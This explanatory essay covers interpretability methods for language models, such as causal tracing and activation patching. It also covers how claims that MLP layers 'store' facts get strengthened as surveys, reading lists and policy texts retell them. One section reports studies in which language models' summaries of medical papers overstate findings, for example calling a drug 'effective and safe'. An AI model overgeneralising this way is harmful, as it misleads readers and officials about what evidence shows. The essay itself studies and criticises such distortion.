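# How Interpretability Findings Are Simplified in Surveys, Reading Lists and Policy Debate

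## Neurons, layers and the evidence for what they do

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. A network's designers choose how it learns, but nobody writes the rules it ends up following, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of the field's best-known results are claims about which layers hold facts, which neuron holds a given fact, or which pattern of activity stands for a given concept. Surveys, reading lists and policy documents repeat these claims, usually in far fewer words than the original papers.

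In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how language models complete sentences about well-known subjects, such as the Space Needle in Seattle. Under a heading that calls the idea a hypothesis, they wrote that "we posit a specific mechanism for storage of factual associations", which involves the model's feed-forward networks (FFNs). *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) listed their paper among studies that "have demonstrated that FFNs store knowledge". The stronger wording has some basis in the original paper, whose abstract says the results "confirm an important role" for these components in storing facts. Some later writers kept the caution. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), a philosophical paper, says only that Meng and colleagues "suggest" that facts are stored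 there. Whether "posit" and "demonstrate" differ in more than tone here depends on what the experiments were able to show.

### One prompt through a transformer

A language model given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses this prompt as a worked example, with nine tokens because "Needle" splits into "Need" and "le". The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and revises these vectors in a series of layers. GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model that Hase and colleagues studied, has 28 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "of" into a probability for every possible next token. In the paper's example, "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.923.

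Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer changes each vector by adding two things to it:

new vector = old vector + attention's contribution + MLP layer's contribution

Each component of a transformer adds to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream, and none overwrites it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this is a large part of why transformers suit interpretability research: the final vector is a sum, so researchers can ask what each component added.

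Attention moves information between positions. In GPT-style models it moves information only forwards, so a position cannot draw on later tokens. In the Space Needle prompt, the model's computation at "le" therefore cannot depend on "city", which comes later. If a layer there produces something about Seattle, it does so without information from the later words that make the prompt about location. But the model has to produce the answer at "of", and only attention can carry the information there.

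The MLP layer processes each position separately. In its standard form it computes W₂ · σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the vector at that position. The matrix W₁ typically expands h into a much longer list of numbers, the function σ acts on each number (the original transformer's version sets negative ones to zero), and W₂ shrinks the result back to the original size. A neuron is one entry in the longer list. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also look for features, which are directions or units in the activity that they take to represent something.

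The numbers in W₁ and W₂ are weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular prompt, so they change with the prompt. If a model can complete the Space Needle sentence today and again tomorrow, whatever lasts in between has to be in the weights. A claim about storage is therefore a claim about weights, but most interpretability experiments read or change activations, which gives only indirect evidence for it. Meng and colleagues recognised this, so after experiments on activations had pointed them to certain MLP layers, they ran a second set in which they altered the weights.

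### Reading, removing and swapping

Probing tests whether a researcher can read some piece of information out of the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the basic method, which is to train a classifier to predict a property from the model's internal vectors. For the Space Needle, one could record the vector at "le" in a middle layer, do the same for a few thousand other landmarks, train a simple classifier to name the city, and test it on landmarks it was not trained on. A high score would mean the vectors contain information about the city.

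*Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the main worries about what a probe's results show. A probe's accuracy depends on both what the vectors contain and what the probe itself can learn, so Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same probe on randomised labels as a control. A powerful enough probe can recover any property that is computable from the input. A failed probe proves little either, since the information may be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect. Vectors can also contain information that the model does not use. *Position* (2026), a paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues on causal claims in interpretability, cites 2021 work by Elazar and colleagues, who found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the model's task.

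In ablation, a researcher removes part of a model to see what breaks. The researcher does this by overwriting the part's output with zeros or with its average over many texts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, also lists replacement with random values and with activations resampled from other inputs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked one component at a time in four models and measured factual recall. Blocking early MLP layers hurt recall badly in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, blocking early attention layers also did substantial damage. The paper concludes that GPT and LLaMA "primarily store factual associations" in the early MLP layers, while the other two keep a substantial portion in early attention layers.

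The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. An early layer might hold the fact, or it might do preparatory work that later layers need in order to find it, such as joining "Need" and "le" into one name. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, raise a related problem with ablation. The activations for a sentence about the Colosseum reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and removing a part can disturb any of these. Ablation can also understate a part's role, because in some models other components compensate when one is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

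Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and, partway through, replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Seattle", that activation carried something that distinguishes the two landmarks. Repeating this for every layer and position produces a map of these effects. Causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues used, is similar but corrupts the subject's tokens with random noise instead of using a second prompt. In Hase and colleagues' example, the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

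The parts of a model that a patching experiment can find depend on the choice of second prompt. Changing the landmark reveals parts that deal with the landmark, while changing only "city" to "country" reveals parts that select which attribute to report. The experiment cannot detect parts that behave identically on both prompts, even if they are essential to the model's output.

The direction of patching also affects which components a researcher finds. Patching activations from an intact run into a damaged one shows which are sufficient to restore the answer, while patching from damaged into intact shows which are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings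 back "Prize", but restoring the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still damaged. A researcher who patched only from intact to damaged would report the neuron and miss the head it depends on.

The toy case also reveals an oversimplification in *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts. The guide correctly explains that a shift in the output shows that an activation is sufficient in that context. But it adds that if the output stays the same, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere", which would be wrong for the attention head above.

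Even a careful result holds only for the kind of prompt that produced it, and it can also depend on the details of the procedure. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that changing the measure of success or how the prompt was corrupted could change the interpretation.

### Three levels of causal evidence

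In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl gives a general scheme for sorting evidence of this kind into three levels. Association concerns which things occur together. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. This is written P(y | x), the probability of y given that one has observed x. Intervention, written P(y | do(x)), concerns what happens if someone acts. Old sales records cannot show what doubling the price would do, because customers will react to the change. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if something in the past had been different, such as whether a headache would have stopped without the aspirin. No amount of evidence from a lower level is enough to answer a question from a higher one.

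Joshi and colleagues apply the scheme to interpretability, listing for each level what a result licenses and what it does not. For the Space Needle prompt it comes out roughly like this:

| Level | Evidence | A sentence it licenses | A sentence it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe names the city from the vector at "le" | "The city can be decoded from this layer." | "The model uses this layer to recall the city." |
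| Intervention | Patching this layer moves answers from "Rome" towards "Seattle" | "Changing this layer affects the answer on the prompts tested." | "This layer is the mechanism for recalling cities." |
| Counterfactual | A causal model of one particular run, including what stays fixed | "In this run, the model would have answered 'Rome' had this layer held its Colosseum value." | "This layer stores the locations of landmarks." |

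Neural networks fit Pearl's top level, counterfactuals, a little awkwardly. He sets counterfactuals apart partly because nobody can give a patient the drug, then go back and see how the same patient would have done without it. With a language model, one can do something very similar by running the same weights on the same prompt again with one vector changed. Joshi and colleagues argue that such patching still does not deliver counterfactuals, because it comes without a structural model of how the hidden variables interact and which of them should stay as they were. Their objection seems strongest when the question is about a concept, such as what the model would have output had it placed the Space Needle in Rome, since a vector copied from another run may carry more than that concept. When the question is only about this vector in this run, the second run seems to give a fair answer.

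Nothing in that dispute justifies the word "stores". Joshi and colleagues put "is decodable from" at the first level, "causally affects" at the second and "stores" at the third. Even third-level evidence may not be enough for "stores", since by their own account a sound counterfactual about one run does not justify the claim "layer 5 encodes location". Saying that an MLP layer stores the Space Needle's location means that the fact is in that layer's weights and does not merely pass through the layer. It also suggests that the model would lose the fact without those weights, that no second copy exists elsewhere, and that the model uses the same weights when the question is worded differently. Patching one set of prompts establishes none of this. Meng and colleagues went on to rewrite the weights so that the model gives a new answer, which is better evidence. It directly supports the claim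 that a layer can hold a fact, but leaves open where the old fact was.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often write "encodes" when they mean only "is decodable from". In a pilot study, they found a mismatch between verbs and methods in about half of the claims they examined, which they attribute to unsettled vocabulary and not to bad experiments. Among specialists, objecting to such wording is probably pedantic. But in everyday use, something "stored" in a known place can be fetched, replaced or thrown away, and a reader who does not know the experiments has no reason to take "stores" in any other sense.

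### Surveys, reading lists and policy submissions

That misreading is more likely with some documents than others. A survey condenses a research literature for readers, mostly researchers and students, who need to know what a field has found without reading several hundred papers. In a survey that runs to well over a hundred pages before the references, Barez and colleagues try to answer whether understanding models makes them safer. Some surveys are also written for practitioners. In *Memory in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) aim to give industry a method for building reliable applications. Readers like these can usually check a claim they doubt, though a survey is meant to spare them that work.

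A single researcher or course organiser often compiles a curated reading list, choosing and ordering the items a newcomer should start with and describing each in a line or two. Its readers are students and people moving into the field. Each entry links to the original, but if readers decide to skip a paper, the description may be all they read of it.

A policy submission responds to a government's call for evidence or a legislature's inquiry. It is meant to inform a decision and usually argues for one. Officials, legislators and their staff generally read it alongside many others, and few have the time or training to check whether a cited machine-learning paper presents a claim as a hypothesis. If they read that a model stores its facts in known layers, they could reasonably conclude that a regulator might order a company to delete a particular fact.

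## How a scientific claim changes when it is retold

A researcher writes "we suggest that", a survey author changes this to "researchers found that", and an adviser who has read only the survey writes "it is known that". The survey author and the adviser each changed a few words and could probably defend the change. An official can then come to believe that a regulator could order the deletion of one fact from a model, even though nobody lied or misread a paper.

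### Simplification, error and fair summary

A retelling is any later statement of a finding, whether in a citing paper, a survey, a course or a policy document. A retelling simplifies a finding when it drops or changes something and, as a result, its intended readers believe more than the evidence supports. They may hold the claim too confidently, apply it to too many cases, or credit part of a model with too large a causal role. Nearly every retelling leaves something out, but it is still a fair summary if its readers' beliefs stay within the evidence.

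A simplification leaves the original claim recognisable but omits or strengthens part of it, whereas an error replaces it with a different claim, such as a wrong percentage or a result from another paper. The border is blurry because a claim strengthened far enough becomes false. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a comparison of two texts can rarely reveal. A simplification can also be true. For example, a layer may store the facts that a survey says it stores, even if the cited experiment did not show that it does.

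Simplification takes at least five forms. In a hypothetical paper, researchers disable layer 12 of one small language model and write: "In most runs, disabling layer 12 lowered this model's accuracy on questions about capital cities. The model may look capitals up there." A year later, another team finds that disabling any of several other layers lowers accuracy just as much.

| Form | Invented retelling | Change from the original |
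|---|---|---|
| A lost qualification | "Disabling layer 12 lowered the model's accuracy on capital cities." | "In most runs" has gone. |
| A widened scope | "In most runs, disabling layer 12 lowered language models' accuracy on factual questions." | One model has become language models, and capitals have become facts. |
| A hypothesis restated as a finding | "The researchers found that the model looks capitals up in layer 12." | "May" has become "found". |
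| A verb raised to a stronger causal level | "Layer 12 of this model stores capital cities." | An effect on accuracy has become a claim about storage. |
| A missing rebuttal | The paper's first sentence, word for word, in a survey written two years later | The wording is intact, but readers never hear about the other layers. |

A qualification is any wording that limits a claim's certainty or scope, so widening the scope is one way of losing a qualification. Widening has its own row because the writer usually also adds something, such as the plural in "language models".

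A single sentence often changes a claim in several ways. As a description of Meng and colleagues' paper, the statement that studies "have demonstrated that FFNs store knowledge" presents a hypothesis as a finding and extends it beyond GPT models. The verb "store" is no stronger than the original wording, since the paper already described storage. A missing rebuttal is the hardest change to spot, because every word may match the source. A survey author who wrote before the second team published its rebuttal did nothing wrong by leaving it out.

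The sentence "One study has linked layer 12 of a small model to its recall of capital cities" is harder to judge. It leaves out the method, the number of runs, the size of the drop and the researchers' hypothesis. It is still a fair summary, because "linked" is such a weak claim that readers are unlikely to infer anything the experiment failed to support, even after the second team's result. A much longer sentence that named the model, its size and the number of prompts could still mislead if it ended by saying that layer 12 "stores" the capitals. But whether the short summary is fair can depend on the audience. In a briefing on whether companies can delete facts on request, an official might well take "linked to" to mean "located in".

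### Journals, textbooks and popular science

In the 1930s, the microbiologist Ludwik Fleck drew on the history of syphilis research to describe how scientific claims come to sound more certain as they are retold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck*, he linked a claim's wording to the people who write and read it. Scientists working on a problem write journal papers for one another and use phrases such as "it seems that". Specialists with a broader view then select from these provisional claims and combine them into textbooks. In Fleck's words, "The textbook changes the subjective judgment of an author into a proven fact." Popular works for people outside the field go further and use phrases such as "it is a fact that".

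Fleck thought popular writing sounded so certain partly because it has no room for the complications professionals meet every day, and partly because its author addresses the public as an authority. Wang explains in *Dismantling the deficit model of science communication* that Fleck believed popular works omit both technical detail and whatever experts still dispute, which makes the resulting knowledge "simplified, lucid, and apodictic" (stated as beyond dispute). Fleck also noticed that this certainty affects research, since future scientists usually first meet their subject through popular books.

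He did not regard all this as corruption. He thought that ideas change a little whenever one person passes them to another, even between two experts, and that facts come into being through such exchanges. Whether or not that theory is right, moving from "it seems" to "it is" can be proper if a community has tested the claim in the meantime. It is a simplification only if the evidence is no stronger than before. This is a real danger in a young field, because surveys, which serve partly as textbooks, may appear before anyone has had time to repeat the experiments.

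Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described a similar process in *Laboratory Life* (1979), a study of a biology laboratory. They sorted scientific statements into five types, from open speculation to knowledge so familiar that nobody states it. A statement moves towards the familiar end as writers stop mentioning who claimed it and on what grounds.

### One claim traced through 242 papers

To see how much such changes can matter, Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, followed one medical claim through the English-language papers in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research. Many papers stated that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis. Greenberg found 242 papers that addressed the claim, connected by 675 citations. These citations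 formed 220,553 chains of papers supporting it.

The last number is less impressive than it looks because chains multiply. Three citations that misdescribed one study's results led to 7,848 supporting chains over ten years. The 675 citations are a better measure of the size of the literature.

Greenberg sorted the distortions he found into three groups. The first, citation bias, is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Ten papers contained original data on whether these molecules were abnormally present in patients' muscle. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations, about 50 each, while the other six received about two each. Three of the neglected papers had examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. Two other neglected papers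 came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, which suggests that authors were avoiding the results rather than the researchers.

Amplification means citing papers that contain no data on a claim, such as reviews, as though they added support. One review article appeared in 63% of all the citation chains. Amplification has no counterpart among the five forms of simplification, because a claim can look better supported each time someone repeats it, even if nobody changes its wording.

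Greenberg called the remaining group invention. It includes citation transmutation, in which a hypothesis becomes a fact through citation alone. One paper had proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper cited it for the claim, stated as fact, that the deposits come before other damage. In citation diversion, an author cites a result but alters its meaning. Three later papers cited one study as confirmation, although it had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. A dead end citation leads to a paper that does not address the claim. Nine of the 37 citations given for the protein's early appearance were dead ends. Most of this goes beyond simplification into error, but transmutation is the same as restating a hypothesis as a finding.

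The distortions also reached research funders. Greenberg requested 27 funded grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine. Eight of the nine contained citation bias or invention, sometimes in the passage that justified the proposed work.

Greenberg's study covers one claim that he selected, so it shows that citation can build up a claim in this way, but not how often this happens. He did not test whether the claim was true. Interpreting what a citing sentence means also takes judgement, and a second investigator checked only 17% of the papers. There are signs of the same pattern in other fields. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of operations to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs, describes it among 51 follow-up studies, with only two citations to a paper that questioned the operation. Outside medicine, *Widely cited global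 irrigation statistics lack empirical support* used citation networks of 764 and 2,926 documents to trace claims about irrigation's role in food production and water use. But Greenberg's case may be extreme. In research on the chemical bisphenol A, *Selective citation in scientific literature* found that papers reporting harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers reporting none.

### How often citations misstate their sources

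Medicine also has the best-developed measurements of how often citing statements misrepresent their sources. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 such statements, which they call quotations. They estimate that 16.9% are wrong in some way and that 8.0% contain a major error, meaning that the source does not support the claim at all. For example, one paper made a confident statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome but cited sources that never mentioned the condition. An example of a minor error is writing "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The studies vary so much that a new one could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

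Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, gave a higher estimate of 25.4%. The later review found no improvement since the 1980s, so its lower figure does not mean that authors have become more careful. Much of the difference comes from how the rate was calculated. Many early studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, although a paper may cite the same reference several times. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* pointed out that writers had often presented this ratio as a percentage of quotations. Counting by quotations reduced its own estimate from 24.1% to 14.5%. When Baethge and Jergas adjusted for repeated citations in the 28 studies behind their 2015 figure, they got 17.0%.

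None of these figures measures how often claims are simplified. Someone checking whether a source supports a statement might well accept a sentence that had dropped a "may" or slightly widened the claim's scope, while others might call it a minor error. Simplified claims could therefore be considerably more common than 16.9%, even within medicine.

### Summaries written by language models

Many readers now ask a language model to summarise a paper, which adds another retelling. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from ten models. They checked whether each summary turned a result about specific people, or a stated number of people, into a claim about a whole category, changed a past-tense result to the present tense, or turned a description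 into a recommendation. One abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When Peters and Chin-Yee asked only for a summary, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies raised these numbers to 87, 80 and 93, but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 31 to 24. Human experts' summaries of the full articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, did not differ significantly from the originals in this respect. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier and several generations have followed, so these numbers should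 not be taken as rates for current systems.

The paper's own figures are easy to exaggerate. Peters and Chin-Yee report that the tendency to generalise rose to "39 times" for LLaMA 3.3 70B, but this is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and when an outcome is common, a ratio of odds can be much larger than a ratio of counts. Here the counts were 89 summaries against 20 abstracts, or about four and a half times as many. Peters and Chin-Yee also report that Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, and they suggest using Claude for this work, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced broad conclusions in 40 of 100 summaries, twice the number in the abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, which was enough to cross the threshold for statistical significance.

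A broad claim in a summary may also come from the original paper. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already contained a broad conclusion, which a faithful summary would have repeated whether or not it was justified. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether these conclusions were justified, and many may have been, since generalising is a normal part of science.

### Strong wording in the original papers

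In their pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined the original wording of interpretability papers and found a mismatch between verbs and methods in about half of the claims. They took 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026, chosen to cover the field's main methods. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted the claims and rated each one twice on Pearl's three levels of causal evidence, once for what the method could establish and once for what the wording asserted. If a paper used a probe, which supports only an association, to claim that a model "encodes" something, the wording was two levels too strong. Reporting a patching experiment as the discovery of "the circuit" for a task was one level too strong.

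By this measure, 99 of the 185 claims that could be scored, or 53.5%, were worded more strongly than the method supports. Of these, 76 were one level too strong and 23 were two levels too strong. Twelve of the 99 were judged too strong only because of a conventional phrase such as "the circuit", which may just mean the circuit the researchers found. If those 12 are not counted as too strong, the figure falls to 47.0%.

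Joshi and colleagues tested the reliability of these numbers in two ways. Human-led checks against the original papers covered 43 of the 186 claims, and 84% of those needed no correction. Seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 again, then rated all the claims using the same instructions. Their agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The threshold for substantial agreement, set in advance, was 0.6. The models reached 0.66 on the methods but only 0.56 on the wording, and all seven agreed about the wording of just 34.4% of claims.

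The share of claims rated too strong ranged from 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% with Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 rated 41.9% too strong when it worked from a fixed prompt, without the tools and human oversight of the first round. Joshi and colleagues describe 47–54% as the robust range, but that range accounts only for different coding rules, and changing the rater makes a bigger difference. "Around half" is a fair summary, and the decimal places mean little. The models probably learned from much of the same interpretability literature, so they may also share mistakes that no measure of agreement would reveal.

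Another limitation is that Joshi and colleagues instructed the models to rate "may encode" at the same level as "encodes", because they wanted to know what a hurried reader or a policymaker might take away. A paper that offers storage only as a hypothesis can therefore count as overstated. Because the results are about verbs, they cannot show how often authors hedge or how often later writers remove the hedges.

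The rate was almost the same for claims in abstracts, where authors have little space, as for claims elsewhere (53.3% and 52.9%). Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign of a habit across the field. They may be right, but only 51 claims came from outside the abstracts, so a difference of ten percentage points could easily go undetected.

Some of the strong wording in surveys and policy documents must therefore have started in the papers. Joshi and colleagues describe an unnamed paper that used causal tracing and weight editing. It says in some places that parts of a model "store" facts and elsewhere, more cautiously, that they mediate the model's predictions. A survey that repeats "store" reports the paper accurately, but readers may still believe more than the experiment supports. To find where a claim became stronger, one has to compare the retelling with the paper's wording, and that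 wording with the experiment.

Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their figure as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. They measured whether a sentence could be read as claiming more than the method supports, which can happen even when the result is sound. One of their examples of strong wording is a paper that claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm a model had learned, and several groups have since replicated that paper's findings.

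To help authors match words to evidence, they offer a seven-item checklist. For the experiment in which a researcher patches one layer's activity from the Space Needle prompt into the Colosseum prompt, a completed version might look like this:

| Item | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What am I measuring? | The change in the probability of "Seattle" after patching this layer |
| What level of evidence does my method provide? | Intervention |
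| What level does my claim require? | Intervention, for "changing this layer affects the answer" |
| Is the evidence at least as strong as the claim? | Yes; for "this layer stores the answer", no |
| Which alternatives have I not ruled out? | Patching other layers may have the same effect |
| What did I vary to test robustness? | The landmarks and the wording of the prompt |
| What does the result apply to, and not beyond? | This model and English sentences about where landmarks are |

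The last answer is probably the most useful to anyone retelling the result, since a survey author could copy it almost unchanged. The checklist is less reliable on verbs. It gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association, but the pilot study's instructions put "encodes" at the counterfactual level. If a researcher trained a probe and wrote "encodes", the sentence would satisfy the checklist but count as two levels too strong under the study's instructions. Writing "is decodable from" would satisfy both.

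## The claim that facts are stored in the middle layers

Meng and colleagues proposed in 2022 that GPT models store facts in their middle MLP layers, building on an earlier paper that described MLP layers as a kind of memory. Later writers also cite that earlier paper for the idea that MLP layers hold knowledge, although its experiments had little to do with facts.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

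Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wanted to explain what MLP layers do, since these layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. They compared them to a key-value memory, which is a list of pairs. Such a memory compares an input with every key and returns a mixture of the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well. An MLP layer computes nearly the same thing. Leaving out the constants b₁ and b₂, its output is

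m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h)

Here h is the vector at one position, each key kᵢ is a row of W₁ and each value vᵢ is a column of W₂, so every neuron has one key and one value. This formula holds for any MLP layer, even one with random weights, so it cannot show that a layer stores anything. Geva and colleagues therefore had to check whether the keys and values of a trained model mean something.

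"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles. It sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer at random and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25 passages. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

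The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a ranking of possible next words, then checked whether its top word was the one that had actually followed the neuron's most activating passage. In the first ten layers, the two almost never matched. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to only 3.5%, though that is thousands of times better than chance. Single neurons also rarely determined a layer's output. For at least 68% of inputs, the layer's top-ranked next word was not the top word of any of its values.

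Geva and colleagues did not ask the model to complete a factual statement in any of these experiments. They deleted words from some inputs to see how neurons responded, but they did not alter any neuron or weight to see how the model's predictions changed. They expected their results to hold for other transformers but left testing this to future work. Their wording also softens between the abstract, where they "show" that MLP layers "operate as key-value memories", and the conclusion, where they "propose" that the layers "emulate" them.

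*Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, the first version of a 2022 paper by Meng, Bau and colleagues, cites work by Geva and colleagues for the "view that MLP layers store knowledge". It also describes them as having found memories of "entities and information associated with that entity" in a masked language model, which fills in blanks. But the model Geva and colleagues studied predicted next words, and many of the patterns they found were as simple as text ending in "press". The paper that made the storage claim famous had therefore restated an earlier finding in stronger terms.

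### Causal tracing, run by run

Meng and colleagues tested facts directly in their own experiments. Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probabilities below are invented.

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt, and the researcher saves every activation. "Seattle" gets a probability of 0.80.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before they enter the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.05.
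3. **Restored run.** The researcher adds the same noise but, at one position and layer, puts back the saved vector from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual. "Seattle" recovers to 0.50.

Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted) = 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted) = 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45

Restoring this one vector recovers 60% of the probability lost to the noise. Restoring the vector at "city" might raise the probability only to 0.06, an indirect effect of 0.01. The researcher repeats the third run for every position and layer, then averages the resulting maps over many prompts. A nine-token prompt in a 48-layer model requires 432 of these runs.

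Meng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and used 1,000 statements that it completed correctly. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring vectors had large effects at the end of the prompt in the late layers, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. It also had large effects at the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, which Meng and colleagues called a new discovery. To see which components were responsible, they also restored the MLP and attention contributions separately.

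| What they restored | Where | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| One whole vector | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 points |
| MLP contributions from ten neighbouring layers | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Attention contributions from ten neighbouring layers | Last subject token | 1.6 points |
| Attention contributions from ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the prompt, around layer 32 | about 8 points |

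The last figure follows from probabilities in the paper's appendix. For the whole vector, the appendix implies an effect of about 6.5 points, but the main text gives 8.7.

The main evidence for a special role for MLP layers is that their average indirect effect is 6.6%, compared with 1.6% for attention, but this contrast applies only at the last subject token. At the end of the prompt, attention has an effect at least as large. Meng and colleagues interpret this as attention fetching a fact that the MLP layers have already recalled. That is plausible, but the effect sizes alone do not establish it.

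The MLP figure also depends on restoring ten layers at once. When Meng and colleagues restored a single MLP layer's contribution, the effect was "generally negligible", which they took as a sign that the information builds up across layers. The experiment could therefore only narrow the effect to a band of layers covering roughly a fifth of the model's depth.

Averages also hide differences between facts. The probability recovered to 23.6% on average, close to the original 27.0%, when the best band of layers and the best position were chosen separately for each statement. It recovered to only 15.0% with one band and position for all statements. Picking the best of many results inflates the higher number somewhat, but some of the gap probably arises because the decisive place varies from fact to fact. The appendix includes clear exceptions to the rule about the last subject token. The decisive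 word was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric".

In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored a vector as before but froze the MLP layers at that position in their corrupted state. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost most of their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept it. Early vectors therefore seem to have their effect through the middle MLP layers, whereas later ones already contain what those layers added. This is better evidence than the map alone that the middle MLP layers play a role in recall.

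### How far the tracing result holds

The result depends a good deal on the choice of noise. Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five layers at a time. They found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak barely stood out when they swapped in a different subject instead. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They suspect that noise puts the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text. However, they do not call the original result illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak.

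The pattern extends beyond GPT-2 XL, though perhaps not to every model. Meng and colleagues found similar traces in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, with early attention more visibly involved. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* applied causal tracing to 17 models and found the same split as in its blocking experiments, with early attention mattering more in Qwen-based models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead treats Qwen's early attention as secondary. It found the early MLP site in all four models it traced, including Qwen and models that generate text by filling in masked words.

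The last subject token may not be special for the Space Needle prompt itself. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) traced the prompt in Pythia-12B and found that restoring any of the three subject tokens largely recovered "Seattle". This result comes from one prompt in one model, and the same experiment on five smaller Pythia models was uninformative because they gave "Seattle" almost no probability even without noise.

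### The localized factual association hypothesis

From their traces, Meng and colleagues posited a mechanism. Each middle MLP layer receives a vector that identifies the subject and adds properties that the model has memorised about it. These additions accumulate over several layers, and attention then copies the total to the end of the prompt. The hypothesis places a fact along three dimensions:

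- **Module:** in the MLP layers, not in attention.
- **Layer range:** in the middle layers.
- **Token position:** at the last token of the subject, which is where the model looks the fact up.

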